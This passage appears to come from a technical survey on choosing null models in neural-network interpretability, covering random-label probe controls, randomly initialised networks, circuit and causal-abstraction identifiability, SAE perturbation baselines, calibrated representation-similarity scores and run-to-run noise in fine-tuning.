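Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's learned word vectors. The table shows the results of the simplest probe for each task. In the dependency task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For example, a subject depends on its verb.

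| Activations from | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Dependency accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

ELMo's second layer is barely better than the untrained network on part-of-speech accuracy. But its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower, so a probe has more difficulty recognising individual words there. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must rely on something the network has computed. This inference requires both accuracies, because a layer can also gain selectivity just by losing information about which word it is processing. On the dependency task, the advantage over the untrained network is clear from accuracy alone, probably because a word's identity is less useful for predicting its place in the sentence.

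### Are random labels a fair control?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best a probe can do is therefore memorise each word's label and guess for unknown words. Its success at this is weak evidence of how it solves a task that depends on context.

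Another problem is that success on random labels may not depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to read properties from a language model. Its accuracy on random labels was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random labels also varied with the activations in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, where the same type of probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7%. Selectivity is therefore easier to interpret when comparing different probes on one layer than when comparing layers.

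*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A long list of memorised labels takes more bits than a general rule, even if both give the same accuracy. According to the paper, this method does not require tuning the probe to make it selective.

### Shuffling labels between examples

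A probe trained on few examples can fit its training data even when the labels are meaningless. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used only 100 prompts to train probes with 8,192 inputs. The probes predicted which of two kinds of response a language model would give, before the model began to answer. The study tested every probe on held-out prompts. For each layer, it also shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the entire procedure each time, including the choice of the probe's settings. The accuracy with real labels had to exceed the accuracy with shuffled labels.

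This null model removes every connection between the activations and the labels, so it can rule out a chance result but not an uninteresting connection. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had to deal with such a connection when using probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched (copied) into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position.

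The study used two controls. The first gave all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other connection between activation and outcome. Each probe's score measures how well it ranks successes above failures, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models tested. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than position.

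### Three probes on a hundred random networks

Random labels test the probe itself, and random weights test whether training adds anything for the probe to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments that each compare a trained network with 100 randomised versions of it. The p-value depends on how many of these versions score at least as high as the trained network.

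In the first experiment, probes predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Even in a random network, the average reflects which words the sentence contains, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative sentiment.

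The experiment shows that sentiment probes of this kind, at this sample size, are poor evidence of what BERT has learned. It does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and each probe's accuracy was probably noisy because it had 768 inputs and about 900 training sentences.

A probe classified the part of speech of every token in 500 sentences. The trained BERT did significantly better than the random networks only in its middle layers, and this advantage was much smaller than its advantage over always choosing the most common label. As with ELMo, a word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word's identity. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but the test provides no evidence that they contain more than a random layer would.

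The last experiment predicts the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The randomised versions kept the learned embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. Such a gap is very reliable but can still be small, because the random networks may differ very little from one another.

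### What a guessing baseline leaves out

A probe's lead over guessing has two parts:

trained − guessing = (random − guessing) + (trained − random)

The difference in probe accuracy between the random network and guessing comes from information that is already in the input and survives the random layers. Only the difference between the trained and random networks reflects what training added. A researcher who compares the trained network with guessing measures the sum of the two differences, and so credits the network with patterns that were already in the words.

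Even the random network can be too easy a baseline when random layers destroy information. Suppose the last layer of the trained Pythia had an R² of 0.47, compared with 0 for guessing, 0.38 for the random layers, and 0.45 for the embeddings. Most of its lead over the random layers would then come from preserving what the embeddings already contained. To show that the trained layers build a better representation of space, a researcher also has to compare them with the embeddings.

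The embeddings are also trained, so their R² of 0.45 may include geography that the model learned. It may also come from the names, because a probe could learn that places with "San" in their names tend to lie in certain parts of the world. Randomising the embeddings as well, as Heap and colleagues did in one version of their SAE experiment, would help separate these explanations, because it would remove any learned geography but still let a probe use the names.

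## Can circuits and causal explanations be found in random networks?

Researchers can find causal explanations in random networks if their method is flexible enough. Language models with random weights can score perfectly on a standard causal test, because the function that links their activations to an algorithm can itself carry out the algorithm. There is little direct evidence about circuits (subsets of a network's parts said to carry out a given behaviour) in random networks. But even a tiny trained network can have tens of thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests equally well.

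Circuit and causal explanations both rely on interventions, which give stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because a probe can succeed with information the network never uses. But more than one explanation may fit the results of the interventions. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, up to harmless relabelling.

### Testing a circuit by switching off the rest

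Researchers look for circuits by treating the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are typically attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge carries the output of one node to another. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output. It is faithful if the network still behaves as before when researchers ablate, or switch off, every edge outside the circuit.

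The result depends on what replaces the missing values. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes setting them to 0, called zero ablation, or taking them from a run on a similar prompt. In the Greater-Than task, for example, a model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The replacement prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, so almost any ending is correct.

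Researchers also run the reverse test, switching off the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is necessary, the network should now fail.

A faithfulness score needs a baseline, because random circuits do not always score 0. In *Query Circuits* (2025), they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. A random network is an awkward baseline for faithfulness because its output is already meaningless, which is also a problem for loss recovered.

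### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that the network might be running. For example, to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", the network might work out whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name.

To test this, the researcher runs the network on another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold this fact into the run on the mango sentence. According to the algorithm, the output should change to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

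In the strictest version, the researcher swaps a fixed set of neurons. *Parasite Features* (2026) contrasts this with definitions that let the network encode the information less directly. These use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the coordinates and converts the result back into activations. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximize how often the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's, which is also the result it tests.

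*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how swapping part of an activation can also create an effect that does not occur in normal use. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The left one is 1 for prompt P and −1 for prompt Q, but it does not affect later layers. The right one is 0 for both prompts, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying either neuron's value from P to Q has no effect on the output. But copying P's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves Q's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the right neuron and changes the output, although the network never uses this pathway for either prompt.

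### A network with two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it.

The table shows the output of the network and of the four possible circuits. Switching off a node sets it to 0. In the last two columns, the researcher also overwrites A, which has no effect on circuits where A is switched off.

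| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 1, A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the standard faithfulness test, which uses only the columns without overwriting. Preferring the smallest circuit removes the only one that contains both pathways and leaves "A only" and "B only". No rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between these, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

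Overwriting A distinguishes the circuits. With A set to 1 and X = 0, the network outputs 1, but "B only" outputs 0. With A set to 0 and X = 1, the network outputs 1 because of B, but "A only" outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every column. The proof in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* overwrites both nodes, but overwriting A with each of its two values is enough.

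This is an interchange intervention because A receives the value it would have had on the other input. It can therefore distinguish explanations that ablating the remaining nodes cannot. Adding interventions can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, redundant pathways may depend on the context, so researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate them.

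Tests that remove one component at a time also give misleading results when components are redundant. Switching off either A or B alone never changes the output, so both nodes look unimportant. Researchers have found a similar "hydra effect" in language models, where other components compensate when one is removed.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could list the possible circuits and search extensively for interpretations of them. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They ran each circuit as a separate network, then looked for ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fitted the neurons' activations.

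In one network with seven neurons, 85 circuits were found that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

Some of this ambiguity involves combinations of activations that no input can produce, as in a circuit from a similar network. One neuron computes NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Another computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer reads both, and its activations fit the label "NAND or NOR" as well as the label "copy of NAND". The labels differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens in normal use. Forcing the two neurons to those values could resolve the ambiguity, as overwriting A did.

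The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to places in the network. In the main example, they tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In the similar network, they tested 56 formulas for XOR. Only four had a valid placement, with 12 placements in total. By comparison, that network's 59 perfect circuits had 114,230 sets of labels. The two totals count slightly different things, but the interchange test was clearly more selective, though it still left more than one explanation.

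Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity probably accounts for some of the explanations.

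For random networks, Méloux and colleagues report only that several explanations still exist when a randomly initialised network happens to compute a logic gate. A network that computes XOR has a mechanism for XOR whether or not it was trained, so finding one is not a false positive. The result does show that a perfect circuit is not evidence of training, and that training is not the reason several explanations exist.

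An explanation can be good enough for predicting or controlling a network even if others work equally well. This ambiguity becomes a problem when a researcher claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Causal abstraction becomes trivial if there are no limits on the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

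- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer confuses two inputs, so a layer's activations always identify the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map itself can do the algorithm's computation. A layer's activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no real input produces, so the map can convert it into whichever activation leads to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

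A random language model does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover it. Without a swap, converting the activations and converting them back cancel out, and the network's wrong answer is unchanged. But interchange accuracy is measured after swaps, and each swap lets the map change the output. Whether a map can learn to do this in a random network has to be tested experimentally.

Sutter and colleagues first trained maps for a small network that judges whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With a linear map, which only rotates or reflects the activations, accuracy for two of the algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. Earlier work had interpreted this pattern as a sign of where the network computes the algorithm's variables. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most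 complex map also reached over 80% on a randomly initialised network, compared with about 50% for guessing between the task's two possible answers.

The language model experiments used sentences like the one about the mango and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Its accuracy was lower on the two smallest models after full training.

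The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it. In the vector task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small to extract the information. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences for the language models contained names that were absent from the map's training data, because the map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than how the network identifies the giver.

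### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every step, even before training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely and neared perfect only at the end. A random network is therefore a useful baseline for linear maps, whereas the eight-layer map scores equally well on random and trained networks.

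Restricting the map to linear functions means assuming that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe that the features they study are encoded this way, but give no general rule for how complex a map should be. Some evidence suggests that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss these. Even linear maps may learn part of the answer themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, and one response was to use control tasks with random labels.

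Philosophers have debated a similar problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if the rules for matching physical states to computational states are loose enough, saying that a system runs a given program means very little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the new theorem to this debate. Philosophers had generally assumed that stricter requirements, such as correct behaviour in hypothetical situations, would avoid the problem. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, since a swap creates a hypothetical situation, but that is not enough if the map is unrestricted.

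### Do published circuits beat random ones?

Shi and colleagues applied a series of statistical tests to six circuits. Two were from small transformers that researchers had compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models:

- The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing a surname that appeared earlier.
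- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect object circuit completes sentences like the one about the mango.
- The Greater-Than circuit completes the year in which something ended.

Three of the tests are strict. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to its normal performance. In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a path added at random.

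| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-Than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Of the four circuits from trained models, the two from toy transformers each passed at least one test, and the two from GPT-2 small failed all three. Failing the equivalence test need not mean much, because the test counts how often a circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes if the data do not show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. The minimality failures are easier to interpret, because removing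 about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, left faithfulness almost unchanged.

All four circuits did much better than random ones. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100.

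Random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, however, because omitting one essential edge can stop a circuit from reproducing the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability. The chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Beating random circuits shows that the selected edges matter, but not that they are the only set that works. In the two-pathway network, "A only" also beats the average random circuit.

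Tests that remove the circuit gave less consistent results. For all four circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. For the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only when the replacement values came from an altered prompt, not with zero ablation, so the damage depends partly on how the circuit is removed.

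*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. Removing the selected circuit cut accuracy to between 2% and 11%, while control removals left it at 80% or more.

### How much circuits vary between runs

A circuit might also depend on the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examined this for attribution patching, a fast method for scoring edges. An exact score measures how much the output changes when one edge carries its value from an altered prompt, so each edge needs a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient of the output. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and builds the circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

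Even the exact scores varied between prompts in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. For attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Part of the variation therefore reflects real differences in how much an edge matters for each prompt, and the approximation adds to it.

The researchers then repeated the search on 100 datasets made by drawing prompts from the original data with replacement (the bootstrap). They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which means about 14 shared edges for two circuits of 20 edges each. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

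Resampling gave less stable circuits than new data did, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data. The averages are also not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out one of the three tasks. The overlap of 0.56 may therefore overstate how much circuits would change in a replication.

Changing the search settings had a much larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model, two combinations of settings returned Greater-Than circuits with 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges but disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a model as having no unique circuit for a task if two different circuits are both faithful within a chosen tolerance, and calls the case strong if they barely overlap. The two Llama circuits meet this definition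 only with a tolerance of about 20%. For the indirect object task, the circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap may just mean that the search failed.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Some circuits may meet this standard. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, the overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0, but across only three seeds, each with a different subset of the data.

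Stability alone does not establish whether a circuit is identifiable. Low stability might come from too little data or a poor approximation, and a stable circuit need not be the only correct one, just as a latent that recurs across SAE seeds need not be the only correct description. In the two-pathway network, for example, a search program that breaks ties alphabetically would return "A only" every time.

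## Which null model fits which claim?

A null model fits a claim if it lacks the structure the claim is about and keeps everything else that could affect the score. The choice of null model can change the conclusion. For example, the errors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) look unusually harmful compared with one kind of random perturbation and fairly ordinary compared with another. Related concepts and lists of unrelated words both form neat geometric shapes inside a language model.

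### What each null model keeps and destroys

The table's last column gives the conclusion that the real score supports if it is clearly higher than the null model's. If it is no higher, the score is not evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Conclusion if the real score is clearly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions | Number of dimensions and samples | All structure | The data has some structure, perhaps just a few directions with high variance. |
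| Gaussian data with matched covariance | Variances and correlations | Clusters, sparsity, heavy tails | The data has structure that variances and correlations do not capture. |
| Activations with each coordinate shuffled separately | The distribution of each coordinate | Relations between coordinates | The coordinates vary together. |
| Whole activations shuffled between inputs | The full set of activations | The link between an activation and its input | The activations are related to the labels, or to another network's activations. |
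| Rotated axes | Distances and angles between activations | The special role of single neurons | Single neurons matter, not just the space they span. |
| Random directions | The network, its activations and the number of directions | The fit between directions and data | Learning the directions helped. |
| Fully random network | Architecture and input text | Everything learned | Training raised the score. |
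| Random blocks with trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | What the layers learned | Training the layers raised the score. |
| Early checkpoint | What the network learned first | What it learned later | Later training raised the score. |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | The link between them | The method found more than a chance fit. |
| Other seeds | Data, architecture and training method | Accidents of one run | The measured difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs. |

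Shuffling whole activations between inputs cannot test an SAE's reconstruction, because the SAE would receive the same vectors in a different order. This shuffle is useful only when a researcher compares the activations with something else, such as labels or a second network.

None of these null models tests whether the network uses the structure. That still takes an intervention, and interventions need baselines too.

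### Perturbations that match real activations

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the network's predictions. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that the reconstruction changes them much more than a random point at the same distance from the original activation does. This suggested that SAEs fail in an unusually harmful way.

The random points in that experiment were isotropic, so every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose 10% of the directions hold 90% of the variance. An isotropic perturbation has about 10% of its squared length in those directions, while noise with the same covariance as the activations has 90% there. If the later layers respond mainly to directions in which activations normally vary, isotropic noise will seem to have little effect, whatever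 it is compared with.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the experiment with better-matched perturbations. Each direction was the difference between two random activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The average change in predictions was generally close to the change caused by the SAE's reconstruction. The two were nearly the same at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, but the match varied considerably between layers.

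The choice of starting point also mattered. An earlier baseline moved the original activation towards another one, which also removes part of the original, so that halfway to the target every feature of the original is at half strength. Lee and Heimersheim found that this changed the predictions more than perturbing the original along the difference between two unrelated activations. When the perturbation did not remove part of the original, differences between real activations were hardly more disruptive than differences between random ones with the same covariance, although earlier work had reported a clear gap.

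The matched baseline also weakens a result in favour of SAEs. Moving an activation along an SAE decoder direction always changed the model's predictions more than moving it in an isotropic random direction. Compared with covariance-matched directions, the effect was larger or smaller depending on the SAE's type and sparsity. A larger effect than isotropic directions therefore doesn't prove that SAE directions are the features the model uses, because any direction in which activations vary a lot may have a similar effect.

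SAE errors can follow a pattern even if they are not unusually harmful for their size. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also perform poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. The matched perturbations are a suitable null model for testing whether the errors are unusually harmful for their size, but not for testing whether they follow a pattern.

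A stricter null model can include the SAE's own latents. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations from latents, using the latents' statistical and geometric properties. These resemble real activations more closely than simpler artificial activations do, but they lack the plateaus around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the output. Real activations therefore have some property that this method doesn't capture.

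### Shapes that any list of words can form

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for that token, called its unembedding. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used these vectors to study how models represent concepts. They reported that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the vectors for the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

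*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same code to concepts that should not have this geometry. One test used emotions, where joy and sadness should point in roughly opposite directions but came out perpendicular. Another used five nonsense categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and polytopes. These patterns also appeared for animals when the unembedding was random and untrained.

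The right angles come largely from whitening, a step in the method that rescales the space so that the variance is equal in all directions. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose that the vectors for "spoon", "Tuesday" and "seven" are perpendicular and have length 1, and that we invent a category containing these three words. Its vector *m* is their average:

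m = (spoon + Tuesday + seven)/3

m · (spoon − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The category's vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any member's vector and its own, even though the category is meaningless. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular. But in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, even random vectors are close enough to perpendicular to look perpendicular in a plot.

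Polytopes are even easier to get. Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points practically always meet these conditions.

The nonsense categories are a good null model for the claim that right angles and polytopes reflect meaning, and that claim fails. They do not refute every claim about the geometry of concepts. Park and colleagues also tested whether concepts that are close in WordNet, a large hierarchy of word meanings, have similar vectors. They compared the cosine similarities between concepts with WordNet distances and used shuffled vectors as a control. High-dimensional geometry alone gives no reason to expect such a match, because it affects all random concepts alike.

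*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that SAE features cluster in space far more than they would if their geometry were random. This is evidence of structure, but a claim that the network learned this structure would also need the same measurement on SAEs trained on a random network.

### Similarity between models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some process images and others text. Researchers test it by giving one network images and another the captions, then computing how similar the two sets of activations are.

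Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that a popular similarity score, linear CKA, is above zero for unrelated networks and rises with their width. CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. For two independent sets of Gaussian activations with *n* inputs, *d* dimensions each and equal variance in all directions, its value is approximately:

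CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks with 1,024 dimensions would have a raw CKA of about 0.5, and two with 4,096 dimensions about 0.8. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it can still rise with width. Raw CKA may therefore increase with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

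To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network so that images no longer match their captions. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, pick the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. The calibrated score is:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and negative results count as zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure, including the repeated search for the best layer.

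In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from width and depth, but not all of it. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for one score based on nearest neighbours, which measures how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Unrelated networks score about 1% (10/1,023) on it, whatever their width. However, the networks did not agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

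The shuffle destroys every connection between images and captions, including those that need no learning. Photos of beaches have similar colours, and their captions share the word "beach", so even two untrained networks might score higher than this null model. The correlation between similarity and capability is better evidence of learning than the similarity itself.

Ratios to a baseline can also mislead. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares the decoder directions of SAEs trained from different seeds. In a small transformer, the average best match was 0.73, or 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. For SAEs on Pythia-410M, the ratio was 4.3 to 4.7. But the random level in the small transformer was about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have reached a ratio of only 3.3. The higher ratios for Pythia therefore don't show that its SAEs were more reproducible.

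A baseline is also specific to one metric, so *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a separate random-dictionary baseline for each of its stability scores.

### Run-to-run noise in fine-tuning

After its initial training on text, a language model is usually trained further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers; in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for its own answers. Researchers often compare a model before and after one of these stages and attribute the differences to the method, but a second run of the same method would also give a somewhat different model.

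In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran 500 text passages through versions of Qwen3-1.7B and used SAEs to find latents in layer 14 that tend to be active together with latents in layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest connections, or edges, for each version. The table converts their results into the number of edges that differ. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, and the DPO runs had as many training steps as the SFT runs.

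| Method | Edges replaced, base model to trained model | Edges replaced between two runs | Trained models further from the base than any two runs from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 294–317 | 175–194 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO | 161–181 | 154–170 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 172–197 | 180–201 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly stands out, and the result held for Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs. DPO is borderline. With fewer or more training steps, three of four runs were outside the range, so the count shows no consistent trend. DPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

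GRPO did not stand out, even though it changed the model. It raised accuracy on its training task, choosing and calling software functions, from 53% to about 89% on 100 test items. Chen and colleagues measured the edges on general text instead of this task, and they describe the result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence of no change.

This null model is hard to reject because it treats the base model as one more run, even though every run started from it. Suppose each run replaces 90 edges that no other run replaces. Each run then differs from the base by 90 edges and from any other run by 180. If every run also makes the same 90 additional replacements, its distance from the base rises to 180, while the distance between runs stays at 180. The test would not detect a difference, even though all runs share half of their changes. A more sensitive test would check whether different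 runs replace the same edges, using a baseline that accounts for weak edges being easier to replace.

The number of runs also limits what this test can prove. If the base model were interchangeable with four reruns, each of the five would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the test cannot guarantee a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect. SFT was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs, but that average came from only four runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all of them were outside the range, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21. Public models often come with a single checkpoint per stage, which gives no estimate of this noise.

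Hardware also contributed noise. Rebuilding the same base model's edges on a different type of GPU replaced about 187 of them, as many as retraining did. In an earlier version of the analysis, which mixed GPU types, DPO's effect appeared to grow with the number of training steps. The trend disappeared when all the comparisons used one GPU type.

After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the top 1% of active latents in layer 22 received 42.9% of the total edge weight, far above the 33% expected from shuffled weights. But the share was already 42.7% in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Shuffled weights are therefore a suitable null model for the claim that the edges are concentrated, while the base model is the right one for testing whether reinforcement learning caused the concentration.

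The other control replaced the SAE with random directions. SFT was then 16.4 standard deviations from the average distance between GRPO runs, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE, and GRPO still did not stand out. The change is therefore real, but it can be detected without learned features. This test used only one set of random directions and did not check whether the SAE's labels describe the change correctly.

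### Noise floors for hidden behaviours

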